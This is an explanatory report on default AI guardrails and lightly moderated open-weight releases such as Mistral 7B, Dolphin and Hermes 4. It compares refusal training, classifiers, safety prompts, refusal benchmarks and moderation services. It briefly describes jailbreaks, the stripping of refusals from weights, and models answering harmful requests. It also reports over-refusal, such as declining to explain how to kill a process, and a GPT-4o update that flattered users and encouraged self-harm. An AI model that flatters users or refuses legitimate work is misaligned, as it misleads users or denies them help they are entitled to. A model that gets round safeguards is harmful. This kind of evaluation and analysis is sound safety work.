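# Default guardrails and lightly moderated releases from open-weight AI startups

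## What are default guardrails, and what does a lightly moderated release leave out?

Default guardrails are the safeguards that apply to an AI language model when the person or company using it hasn't changed any settings. For example, they determine whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb. Large AI companies generally put a lot of work into these defaults. Some startups instead release models that anyone can download, give them little training in refusing harmful requests, and leave customers to add safeguards such as a recommended instruction to the model, a separate filtering service, or their own software. Mistral AI, based in Paris, is a prominent example.

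The argument for light moderation is that a writing tool for crime novelists and a tutoring app for children need different limits, and the company building the product knows which one it is building. But many customers will add no safeguards of their own. To weigh these points, readers need to know where safeguards sit and who can switch them off.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text it produces from a given input. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, even if the licence restricts their use. In late 2025, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models in capability, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

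Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. Pretraining the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took trillions of fragments and 2.1 million hours of computing on high-end chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but only continues whatever text it gets. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the model further on requests paired with good replies until it behaves like an assistant.

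An assistant that follows instructions will tend to follow harmful ones too, so developers use refusal training to try to prevent this. They show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or have it produce several answers and reward the better ones. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, lists both methods and treats their reliability as an open question. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with a variant in which the model learns the company's written safety policies and reasons about them before it answers.

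### One harmful request, five layers

A user who asks a heavily defended chat service for help making an illegal weapon has to get past several separate safeguards.

An input classifier may check a request before the main model receives it. This moderation classifier is a separate model that scores text or images for harm, so that software can block whatever scores above a threshold. Developers usually train one on thousands of examples labelled safe or unsafe under a written policy. The classifier learns to tell the two apart without seeing the policy itself, as OpenAI explained in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The classifier that OpenAI released with that announcement instead reads a customer's written policy each time it is used and reasons about whether the text breaks it. Mistral also sells a moderation filter, but customers have to request it, according to Mistral AI's *Moderation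 & Guardrailing*.

If the request gets through, the model reads it together with a system prompt, which is a block of instructions that software places before the conversation. A safety system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content. It is easy to add, but it is only text, so its effect depends on how well training has taught the model to rank such instructions above the user's requests. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. System prompts can also change during a conversation. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to steer its Claude model's reply, according to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

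The next guardrail is the model's own refusal. Refusal training makes a polite "no" the likely response to a request of this kind, but not a certain one. The weights contain no list of forbidden topics for the software to consult. Odd phrasing can get a harmful request answered, and an alarming word can get an innocent one refused.

An output classifier checks the model's response before the user sees it, so it can catch a dangerous answer to a harmless-looking question. In domains such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers that flag anything possibly relevant, then has a slower reasoning model review what they flagged. In some 2025 launches, this kind of safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the company's total computing, a share few startups could spare.

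All of the above concerns a single exchange, whereas account monitoring covers many. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries to find misuse that looks harmless one message at a time. The company can then warn the user or close the account. According to figures published in July (Anthropic, 2026), it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 and reversed 42,000 of those bans on appeal. The total includes accounts banned for breaking commercial terms or connecting from unsupported regions, so it is not a count of dangerous users. It still gives an idea of how much enforcement a test would miss if it looked only at a model's replies.

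### Who controls each layer

These layers do not all exist everywhere a model runs. The table shows the typical arrangement.

| Layer | Developer's own service | Cloud host | User's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Developer runs it, or offers it as an option | Host supplies it; customer can often adjust it or turn it off | None, unless the user installs one |
| System prompt | Developer writes it for its own apps; business customers write theirs | Customer writes it | User writes it, edits it or deletes it |
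| Model's own refusal | Developer trains it in | Comes with the weights | Comes with the weights; user can alter them |
| Output classifier | Developer runs it, or offers it as an option | Host supplies it; customer can often adjust it or turn it off | None, unless the user installs one |
| Account monitoring | Developer | Host, more closely for some models than for others | None |

Even a developer whose models refuse little has some control over its own service. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* allow it to monitor use by automated means, and its *Usage Policy* provides for suspending or closing the accounts of people who break the rules. Since May 2024 the company has also kept API customers' prompts and outputs for 30 days to look for abuse, according to Open Terms Archive's *Mistral AI retains API prompts and outputs for 30 days* (2024).

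The middle column is less clear-cut because hosts differ. On the older version of Microsoft's Azure portal, many hosted models have a default filter for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, which blocks text it rates at medium severity or above. According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, the customer can switch the filter off with a toggle. The filter also does not run if the customer reaches the model through a programming interface other than the standard one, which seems easy to do without noticing. Elsewhere in its documentation, Microsoft says default safety settings apply to every model in its Foundry catalogue except audio models.

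Amazon's cloud division, AWS, leaves more to the customer. *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes input and output filters that the customer configures. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the customer is responsible for everything that goes into the service and comes out of it, though AWS may run automated abuse detection and can suspend a customer who breaks the terms. AWS stores flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days to check it for abuse, but exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from that rule.

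Almost everything in the table is missing when a user runs the model on their own machine. A developer can ship a classifier or a suggested system prompt with the weights, which can be well worth doing, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that anyone running the model can easily disable them. Nobody can centrally monitor use or recall a bad release. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do that for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written.

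The only guardrails that come with a downloaded model are those that training put into its weights. These include trained refusals and, if the developer removed dangerous material before pretraining, gaps in the model's knowledge. OpenAI removed text on hazardous biology in this way for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues interpret the research so far as suggesting that filtering leaves more lasting gaps when it removes a whole scientific domain, and that it does much less for simple tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to refuse. Users can also strip refusals out of the weights, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that a large share of users lack the skill or incentive to do so, and for them the model keeps its default behavior.

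### What counts as a lightly moderated release

A lightly moderated release refuses or filters little by default, and stronger safeguards are optional or absent. There is no agreed cut-off, but such a release has little protection if customers add none of their own. Advising customers to add safeguards doesn't make a release lightly moderated, because careful developers do that too. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered the training data, trained the models to refuse harmful requests, and tried fine-tuning the larger model for harm to see how dangerous it could become. It still warned that some companies would need extra safeguards to match the protection on its own service.

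People easily confuse a lightly moderated release with other models that answer harmful requests, such as base models. A base model refuses little because it hasn't yet been trained to act as an assistant. The missing refusals matter in a lightly moderated model because it has been instruction-tuned and follows harmful instructions as competently as harmless ones.

Other models answer everything because a third party altered them after release. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular technique in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). If anything, this growth suggests that developers have not loosened their defaults, since people only need to remove refusals from models that have them.

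A guarded model can also be "jailbroken", meaning that an attacker has tricked it with a cleverly built prompt. Its weights are unchanged, and it will still refuse the next person who asks plainly. Red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave, often relies on such prompts. A poor result under attack shows that a model's safeguards are weak under pressure, but it does not establish that the developer left them out. To establish that, a tester has to ask plainly, with every setting untouched.

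### Counting refusals

Testers mostly use three measures. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and safety tests usually report it for harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that draw a response judged harmful. Over-refusal is declining a harmless or legitimate request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) includes the standard example, in which a model refuses to tell a programmer how to kill a Python process (a running program) because of the word "kill".

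Take three imaginary models and give each of them 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmful responses given | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Carefully tuned | 90 | 6 | 5 |
| Lightly moderated | 30 | 60 | 1 |

The carefully tuned model has a refusal rate of 90% on harmful requests, an attack success rate of 6% and an over-refusal rate of 5%. (The four remaining cases are replies that neither refused nor contained anything harmful, such as a vague lecture on chemistry.) The model that refuses everything has perfect refusal and attack success rates, but it is useless, and only its over-refusal rate shows this. A safety score that counts polite refusals as safe misses this problem, which is why *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports over-refusal separately. A low over-refusal rate can also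 be misleading on its own. In the same paper, the unmodified Mistral-7B, an early open-weight model, has an over-refusal rate of just 1.33% because it had no guardrails to misfire.

Some researchers report both kinds of refusal as one figure. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful requests that the model refused with the share of its refusals that were of harmful requests. The three imaginary models would score 0.67, 0.92 and 0.46, so the useless model that refuses everything scores higher than the lightly moderated one. But that ranking depends on the mix of questions. With 900 harmless requests instead of 100, and the same refusal rates, the model that refuses everything drops to 0.18, while the lightly moderated one drops only to 0.43. Real users mostly ask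 harmless things, so it seems better to report the two rates side by side.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found essentially no correlation across 21 models between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032). A sample that small could miss a modest relationship, but one model, Airavata, shows that a model can do badly on both measures. It refused 40.7% of harmless requests and complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. A low refusal rate on harmless requests is therefore poor evidence that a model is lightly moderated.

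Two studies can use the name "attack success rate" for different measurements. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons between these rates do not hold up. The number of attempts alone can produce a large gap. Suppose a model gives a harmful response 5% of the time that a tester tries a given prompt. With one attempt per prompt, the attack success rate is about 5%. If the tester makes ten independent attempts and counts the prompt as a success when any of them works, the rate for the same model is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

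## Which startups have shipped models with few refusals, and what reasons did they give?

Mistral AI released its first language model, Mistral 7B, in late September 2023, a few months after the company was founded. The model readily answered harmful questions, as a safety researcher publicly pointed out within days. By then, Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft engineer, had been publishing models with few refusals for months, with "Uncensored" in their names. Nous Research, another startup, later wrote its own test to show how rarely its Hermes models refuse. Hartford and Nous clearly intended their models to refuse rarely, but Mistral's intentions are less clear.

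### The Mistral 7B release

Mistral announced the model by posting a magnet link on Twitter, without explanation. An online note from the time, *mistral-7B-v0.1*, lists the model as released "with no further information". A magnet link is a short string of text that file-sharing software uses to find a file on the computers of people who already have it. There is no central copy to take down. As 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* pointed out, nobody can delete or change the file as long as one person keeps sharing it.

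Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023), posted on the company's website, describes a base model and Instruct, a version tuned for chat. The licence, Apache 2.0, puts almost no limits on use. Mistral re-ran the standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama models to make the comparison fair, and reported that Mistral 7B beat the larger Llama 2 13B on every one. The post includes no safety test results.

Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, compiled a list of 178 questions with the model's answers. Based on that list and its own tests, 404 Media reported that the model gave instructions for murder and suicide, discussed the benefits of ethnic cleansing, and listed the materials for making an illegal drug. Its refusals followed no obvious pattern. It gave a seven-step answer to a question about attacking a woman in the street, but refused to answer one about beating a wife and referred the user to a therapist.

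Röttger mainly criticized Mistral's lack of disclosure. He told 404 Media that the company had either run no safety evaluations or decided not to publish them, and that if it meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have said so from the start. He thought a well-funded company had a particular duty to be open about this when presenting its model as an alternative to Llama 2, which had safety as a key design principle.

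Mistral then added a note to its release page, as 404 Media established from an archived copy. The company called the Instruct model "a quick demonstration" that the base model was easy to fine-tune, and said the Instruct model "does not have any moderation mechanism." It also said it looked forward to working with the community on ways to make the model respect guardrails. The page is still dated 27 September 2023 and shows no sign of the edit.

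404 Media refers to the model as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which is the base model's name. Röttger's results would mean less if he had tested only the base model, since base models refuse little anyway. But a referral to a therapist sounds like the output of an instruction-tuned model. *XSTest* (2023), a more systematic test suite that Röttger built with colleagues, does cover Mistral's Instruct model. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 contrasting unsafe ones. With no safety system prompt, the Instruct model complied with nearly all the safe prompts and most of the unsafe ones. Meta's two Llama 2 models fully complied with none of the unsafe prompts, but they also refused safe ones most often.

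In *Import AI 342*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2023) saw no apparent attempt to shape Mistral's models for safety, but he also passed on anecdotes from users who found them far more helpful than Llama 2. He wrote that this makes safety work seem "more like a tax than a benefit".

A commenter called Rei didn't see why the release was news, writing under Slashdot's *$260 Million AI Startup Releases 'Unmoderated' Chatbot Via Torrent* (2023) that "Huggingface is jam-packed full of 'uncensored' models." Rei was already using one with 40 billion parameters, more than five times as many as Mistral's, under the same permissive licence. Other developers' models also did badly on plain harmful questions. Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) tested 11 open models with *SimpleSafetyTests*, a suite of 100 prompts that Röttger also worked on, and found critical weaknesses in several of them.

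This reply seems right that Mistral 7B didn't give people access to anything they couldn't already get, but it doesn't address Röttger's point about disclosure. Rei's model was called WizardLM Uncensored Falcon 40B, so anyone who downloaded it knew it was uncensored, whereas Mistral's early users had no such warning.

Later versions of the model seem to refuse more, though this is based only on two users' impressions. In the Hugging Face discussion *This model is censored, don't bother with it*, seedmanc complained that versions 0.2 and 0.3 had abandoned the promising start of 0.1. Another user replied that 0.3 had found the right balance because it held back on things like nuclear weapons but not on swearing and off-color jokes.

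### Hartford's essay and the Dolphin models

Hartford made the first uncensored WizardLM models. *Uncensored Models*, Hartford's May 2023 essay, explains why so many small open models refused requests even though their developers had done little safety work. Developers usually trained these models on questions and answers generated with ChatGPT. Some of those answers were refusals, so the new models learned what to refuse and even how to word it. Hartford trained on similar data with the refusals left out.

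In the essay, Hartford gives four reasons for doing this. Hartford thinks ChatGPT broadly reflects American popular culture and a liberal political bias, and that other groups deserve models of their own. Hartford also argues that refusals get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with an evil character. On ownership, Hartford writes, "It's my computer, it should do what I want." Finally, Hartford makes an engineering argument for "composable alignment", in which whoever runs a model adds the values that suit them. Hartford argues that this only works if the model starts with none built in.

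Hartford disagrees with OpenAI mostly about who adds the limits. The essay calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, and describes OpenAI's alignment as pretty good for general purposes. "I do not oppose alignment," Hartford said in an interview for 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, adding that service providers should handle it, so that Catholic community services and Planned Parenthood can each have an AI that suits them.

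The venture capital firm in that headline gave a grant that paid for the computing behind Dolphin, Hartford's best-known series of models. Hartford said the firm had no control over the project. An early Dolphin model evidently retained some caution. When 404 Media asked it about suicide methods, it first gave a warning and a hotline number, and answered only when the reporter insisted.

Hartford warned in *dolphin 2 6 phi 2* that the model would be "highly compliant to any requests, even unethical ones". His group, Cognitive Computations, pitched a later version more to businesses. *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B* criticizes providers of closed models for changing them without notice, being able to see customers' queries and imposing one set of values on every application. The group promises Dolphin users, "You decide the alignment." It also holds them responsible for whatever they generate, comparing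 the model to a knife, a gun or a car.

Dolphin has kept this policy under new management. Hartford's group now calls itself Quixi AI, and a separate organisation publishes Dolphin. That organisation released Dolphin X1 8B in October 2025, according to Featherless' *Dolphin X1 8B* (2025), and in June 2026 it was still updating models with "Uncensored" in their names. Hartford's group built Dolphin 3.0 from Meta's base model and never taught it to refuse much. Dolphin X1 8B started from Meta's finished assistant instead, so its developers had to train away existing refusals.

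### Nous Research and RefusalBench

Nous Research takes open models from larger companies and trains them further. It released Hermes 4 in August 2025. The versions with 405 billion and 70 billion parameters are based on Meta's Llama 3.1, and the 14-billion version is based on Alibaba's Qwen3. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls the models "neutrally-aligned", while Nous Research's *Hermes 4 14B* describes the smallest one as "aligned to you". These descriptions may not mean the same thing, since a model that adopts a partisan user's values is no longer neutral.

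Nous wrote a test called RefusalBench to measure refusals. It has 166 prompts covering 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply was a refusal. A model scores higher by not refusing, except in three categories where refusal counts as the right response: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm. The scores below are averages over five runs.

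| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B, reasoning before it answers | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.6 |

A high score mostly means that a model seldom refused. It isn't quite the percentage of questions answered, although Nous has since labelled it that way, because of the three reversed categories. If the prompts were spread evenly across all 32, a model that answered everything would score about 91 and one that refused everything about 9. (The true figures are probably a little different, given that gpt-oss-120b got only 5.6.)

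RefusalBench also can't replace an attack success rate. The judge checks only whether a model refused, not whether its answer contained anything harmful, so a vague or useless reply counts the same as a dangerous one. And because Nous picked categories that other companies' models tend to refuse, the scores don't measure how those models treat everyday requests.

The test is more useful as evidence of what Nous wants. Nous treats a refusal as a failure in 29 categories of sensitive request, which few safety researchers would do. But it doesn't treat every refusal as a failure, so it has chosen limits to its own neutrality.

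The scores are also good evidence that Nous's own training is why Hermes refuses little. The largest Hermes 4 started from Llama 3.1 405B, and Meta's version of that model scored 21.7, well under half the score of Hermes with reasoning. Nous lists "reduced refusal rates" among the improvements over Hermes 3.

Nous Research continued the policy with its next model, Hermes 4.3. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* presents a new top score on RefusalBench as an achievement and says the company wanted to give users "the broadest agency in exploration". The 36-billion-parameter model scored 74.6 without reasoning and 72.3 with it. Nous Research compared this with a previous best of 59.5, from the 70-billion version of Hermes 4. But the technical report gives the 14-billion version a score of 74.3 with reasoning. If that figure is right, Hermes 4.3 barely improved on it. The release list in Nous Research's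 *Hermes Agent* shows no newer general-purpose model. The only entries above Hermes 4.3 are two specialised models, for competitive programming and mathematics, and the agent itself, a program that runs on a user's own server and was last released in February 2026.

Dolphin's developers have adopted a similar test. They report that a 2026 model, Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano, answered 100% of the questions, against 59.5% for the 70-billion-parameter Hermes 4. This comparison looks unsound because a perfect score under Nous's rules would require the model to refuse every prompt in the three reversed categories, which seems unlikely for a model its makers call uncensored. More likely, they counted every answer as a success, whereas the Hermes score counts refusals as successes in those categories. They also describe a system prompt meant to make the model as uncensored as possible, so the figure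 may not reflect its default behavior.

### The user's right to decide

Hartford and Nous both rely heavily on the idea that the user should decide what a model will do. Mistral AI made a related argument on the day of the release. In *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), it wrote that developers with a model's weights can choose their own guardrails and "editorial tone" instead of depending on a provider's choices and biases.

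But under these arguments, different people get to choose the rules. Someone who runs Dolphin on a laptop sets the rules, while someone who chats with a company's product gets whatever rules the company picked, just as they would with ChatGPT. Hartford writes about "my computer" in the essay but talks about service providers in the interview. Ownership is a decent argument for letting laptop users set their own rules, but a much weaker one for a product whose thousands of users don't own it, as Hartford's own concession about public chatbots suggests.

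### Neutrality between cultures and values

All three developers also present few refusals as a way to avoid imposing one set of values. Hartford wants Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each to have their own model. Mistral described community-backed models as the surest way to fight "censorship and bias", and said that providers' control over what closed models generate is a "cultural liability". Nous Research announced Hermes 4 as "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned".

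This argument clearly has some merit, since any list of forbidden topics reflects somebody's judgement, and a few American companies write many of the lists. But removing refusals does not make the remaining answers neutral. 404 Media asked two of Hartford's models why some races have lower IQs than others. One replied that there was some evidence for the claim, and the other called it a myth without scientific support. Hartford had the same policy on refusals for both, so the difference presumably came from the underlying models and the rest of the training data, which carry their own biases.

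### Lack of time or staff

None of these developers gave a shortage of time or staff as a reason, and Hartford's stated reasons were about principle. When the venture firm announced its grants, it said that people behind open-source AI projects often lack the resources to finish or maintain them, but it was describing the whole field.

Before the release, Mistral had spent three months assembling a team and building its training system from scratch. *Mistral 7B*, the paper by Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues that followed, calls the Instruct model a "simple and preliminary demonstration" and says it was tuned on public datasets with no proprietary data. Those datasets might also explain the model's odd pattern of refusals. If they contained answers from ChatGPT, as Hartford says such datasets usually did, the model would have picked up scattered refusals that nobody at Mistral had chosen.

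Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) quotes Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of Mistral, defending the company's lightly moderated release: "It was not a mistake." Mensch argued that the best way to make AI safe is to build a model that can answer anything and then instruct it about what it may answer, with the maker of each application responsible for the result. He said this on 4 October, after the criticism, so he may have come up with the justification afterwards. But Mistral had already written about letting developers choose their guardrails when it released the model. It had also closed a €105 million funding round and re-run a long list of benchmarks on its competitor's models, so a lack of money or time probably doesn't explain the light moderation.

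Both accounts are probably partly true. Mistral seems to have built the Instruct model quickly and done no safety work on it, and its founders also believed that a model maker could reasonably leave that work to others. But Mistral published no evidence that it had measured the model's risks, so it can't easily claim that it skipped the safety work knowing how large they were.

Nous deliberately released models with few refusals. It used about 89,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's B200 chips to train the three Hermes 4 models, and its researchers wrote a benchmark specifically to count refusals, so it could have trained the models to refuse more if it had wanted to. Dolphin's developers made the same choice just as deliberately, whatever their budget.

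For some other models, the only evidence is a test score. Dolphin X1 Trinity Nano is a modified version of a small preview model from the startup Arcee. In the Dolphin developers' own test, Arcee's original answered 77.11% of the questions, or 128 out of 166, so they apparently used Nous's prompts. If the count is right, Arcee's preview rarely refused, but Arcee may not have intended that, since companies sometimes release previews before finishing safety training.

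## How do optional safety prompts and separate moderation services work, and what do they miss?

Mensch wanted a model that could answer anything, and he wanted the maker of each application to tell it what it may answer. Mistral's first tool for this was a setting called safe_prompt, which was off by default. When a customer turned it on in a request, Mistral's software put a short safety system prompt before the conversation.

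Mistral's *Safe Prompt* includes the prompt's full text, which is four sentences long. It tells the model to help with "care, respect, and truth", to be useful "yet securely", to avoid "harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content", and to promote fairness and positivity. The prompt names no forbidden subjects, so what the model treats as harmful depends on its training. Taken literally, the ban on "negative" content would also rule out an unfavorable restaurant review. People running a downloaded copy of the model could add the published text themselves if they knew about it.

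### Mistral's test of the prompt

Mistral AI reported in its Mistral 7B paper that the Instruct model declined all 175 unsafe prompts it was given with the system prompt switched on. To measure how much the system prompt hurt ordinary answers, the company ran MT-Bench ten times with it on and ten times with it off. In MT-Bench, a stronger language model grades a chatbot's answers to everyday questions out of 10.

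| System prompt | Average MT-Bench score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.84 | 0.07 |
| Mistral's | 6.58 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2's | 6.38 | 0.07 |

Mistral's prompt lowered the model's score by about 4%, and Meta's Llama 2 prompt lowered it by about 7%. The 4% drop is small, but it moved the model from just above Llama 2 13B Chat, which scores 6.65, to just below it. That may be one reason to leave the prompt off by default.

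The paper also includes one harmless question that sounds dangerous, about how to kill a Linux process. With each company's own system prompt on, Mistral's model gave the right command, while Llama 2 13B Chat refused and said terminating processes could be unethical. Both models answered correctly with the prompts off, so in this case Llama 2's refusal came from its system prompt.

The perfect score on unsafe prompts is weaker evidence than it looks. Mistral didn't report how many of the 175 prompts the model declined without the system prompt, so the paper alone doesn't show how much the system prompt helped. It probably helped a lot, since Röttger and colleagues found that the Instruct model complied with most of their unsafe prompts when it had no safety system prompt. The sample is also small. Even if the 175 prompts were a random selection of harmful requests, a model that answers 1.7%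 of such requests would have about a 5% chance of declining all of them. The paper doesn't explain who judged the replies, and it gives no over-refusal rate, only the Linux example.

Mistral later wrote in its documentation that "our models" decline all the adversarial prompts it tested when the safety prompt is on. It illustrated this with Mistral 7B and the much bigger Mistral Large, but gave no new figures.

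More recent outside evidence suggests that safety prompts are unreliable when the harm is harder to spot. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested attacks in which a model has to combine pieces of information from a long text before the harmful goal becomes clear. A system prompt asking the model to consider the potential harm of the combined information before responding made all three tested models safer, but did not reliably solve the problem. On 100 harmless but sensitive questions, the prompt's effect on refusals varied by model.

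This suggests that a customer shouldn't assume a perfect score on plainly harmful questions carries over to disguised ones, though it isn't a direct check on Mistral's result because the models, prompt and attacks all differed. The customer would also need to measure over-refusal again after switching models.

### Cohere's safety modes

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, also relies on a written instruction, but turns it on by default. Cohere's *Safety Modes* describes two main settings. In contextual mode, the default, the instruction tells the model to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material. It lets the model provide information and creative writing about violence, hate, misinformation or sex, as long as the reply couldn't lead to harm. In strict mode, the instruction tells the model to refuse all of those topics, avoid swearing, and give no instructions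 for illegal or regulated activities.

Cohere gives the example of a request to explain in gory detail how people died of the plague. In strict mode the model apologised and refused, and in contextual mode it explained the disease. The refusal would annoy a history teacher but might suit a bank's customer service chatbot, which has little reason to discuss the plague.

Customers can turn off the safety modes only on models older than Command R7B, which Cohere released in late 2024. On newer models, they have to pick one of the two. Even so, the default, contextual mode, isn't very restrictive. Oracle's *Cohere Command A (New)*, written for its cloud customers, says this mode allows profanity, some toxic content, and sexually explicit and violent content.

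A customer could also easily end up with less protection than they chose. Cohere applies contextual mode to any request that includes documents or tools, whatever the customer selected, so a company that chooses strict mode and then attaches its product manuals gets the looser setting. Cohere also warns that it hasn't optimised the modes for Command A Reasoning when reasoning is switched on, and advises customers to monitor it closely in sensitive contexts.

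Cohere can't control the system prompt once other people run its weights. According to *Command A* (2025), its technical report on an open-weight model, Cohere therefore trained the model to avoid five kinds of harmful content even without a system prompt: violence and hate, misinformation, self-harm, child sexual exploitation, and sexual content. It balanced the refusals in the training data with harmless requests that used similar wording, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse whenever a request contained an alarming word.

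Cohere then tested its own and other companies' models with no system prompt. The safety score below combines the share of safe responses in each category of harm.

| Model | Safety score (%) | Over-refusal on Cohere's own test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.0 | 4.1 |
| Command A | 70.4 | 7.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 45.7 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.5 | 3.5 |
| Command R+ Refresh (Cohere's earlier model) | 30.2 | 5.3 |

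Command A scored 40 points higher than Cohere's earlier model on safety, while its over-refusal rate rose by less than two points. This suggests that a company can greatly change a model's default behavior through training, without a system prompt.

The comparison with Mistral needs more care, because Cohere wrote the test and decided what counted as unsafe. Much of the gap comes from sexual content, where Mistral Large 2 gave a safe response only 8.0% of the time and Command A 63.1%. The models' simple averages across the five categories, which are a few points above Cohere's published totals, differ by 24 points, or about 16 without sexual content. Some of the difference is therefore a disagreement about whether a model should write erotica. But that doesn't explain why Mistral's model also did much worse on self-harm, with 37.0% safe responses against 61.2%.

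### Mistral's moderation service

A system prompt still leaves the decision to the model answering the user. A moderation classifier can check the text separately. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* concludes that permissive models need stronger moderation of this kind when companies deploy them.

Mistral's first version of this idea used Mistral 7B itself as the moderator. Given a "self-reflection" prompt, the model labeled a user's message or its own answer as acceptable or as one of three kinds of harmful content. Mistral AI tested this on its own data, with equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial prompts, and reported 99.4% precision and 95.6% recall in identifying acceptable prompts. At those rates, with 1,000 prompts of each kind, the model would wrongly reject 44 ordinary prompts and let through about six adversarial ones.

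In November 2024, Mistral launched a dedicated moderation service. Mistral (2024) called system-level guardrails "critical to protecting downstream deployments" and said that the same service powered moderation in Le Chat, its own chatbot. Business customers had to add a separate filter themselves.

A customer's software sends Mistral's moderation service either a piece of text or a conversation. For a conversation, the classifier scores the last message in light of the earlier ones. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of content, and the customer's software determines what happens next. Mistral trained the original classifier on eleven languages in particular, and published performance results only from an internal test set.

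The original version had nine categories. Mistral has since replaced it with mistral-moderation-2603, which splits "dangerous and criminal content" into two categories and adds one for jailbreaking. The eleven current categories are:

- sexual content
- hate and discrimination
- violence and threats
- dangerous behavior
- crime
- self-harm
- health advice
- financial advice
- legal advice
- personal information
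- jailbreaking attempts

Some of these categories are not harms in the usual sense. Asking about a medicine's side effects is harmless, but a clothing shop may not want its chatbot to answer. Blocking every message that scores high in any category would turn away many people with ordinary medical or legal questions.

Mistral AI chose the default thresholds that worked best on its internal test set, and customers can set their own. The company warns that customers who rely on raw scores may have to recalibrate when it updates the classifier, since a new version can score the same message differently.

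Customers can also use the service to check the model's answers. In a tutorial written for the nine-category version, Mistral has the chat model write several answers to the same message and sends each one to the classifier. The software compares each answer's highest score in any category and keeps the answer with the lowest. If even that answer scores 0.2 or more, the user gets a standard refusal instead. The design seems sensible, but the customer has to build it and then generate and check several answers for every message.

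### How the service did on real incidents

Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, tested the original Mistral classifier on 68 real, publicly documented conversations in which a chatbot's behavior could damage the company running it. They also made a safe version of each conversation by rewriting the chatbot's replies. A good moderator would flag all the originals and none of the rewrites.

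| Moderator | Unsafe conversations flagged (of 68) | Safe conversations flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given a written policy | 61 | 5 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Mistral's moderation service | 29 | 19 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 8 | 0 |

Mistral's service caught 43% of the unsafe conversations and wrongly flagged 28% of the safe ones. Azure's filter did better on both measures. The paper lists Mistral's false positive rate as 39.58%, but that is the share of its flags that were wrong (19 of 48).

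The service probably performs better than these results suggest on the harms it was built to detect. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, which isn't one of Mistral's categories, and others involved problems such as a chatbot insulting its own company. GPT-4o had an advantage because the researchers gave it descriptions of the hazards in the dataset, and a large model costs more to run on every message. Le Jeune and colleagues also warn against treating such a small dataset as a quantitative benchmark. The test predates mistral-moderation-2603, so the current service may do better.

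Still, a company that buys a moderation service probably hopes to avoid public failures like these. The study is good evidence that a general-purpose filter would have missed many of them.

### What happens in a custom guardrail call

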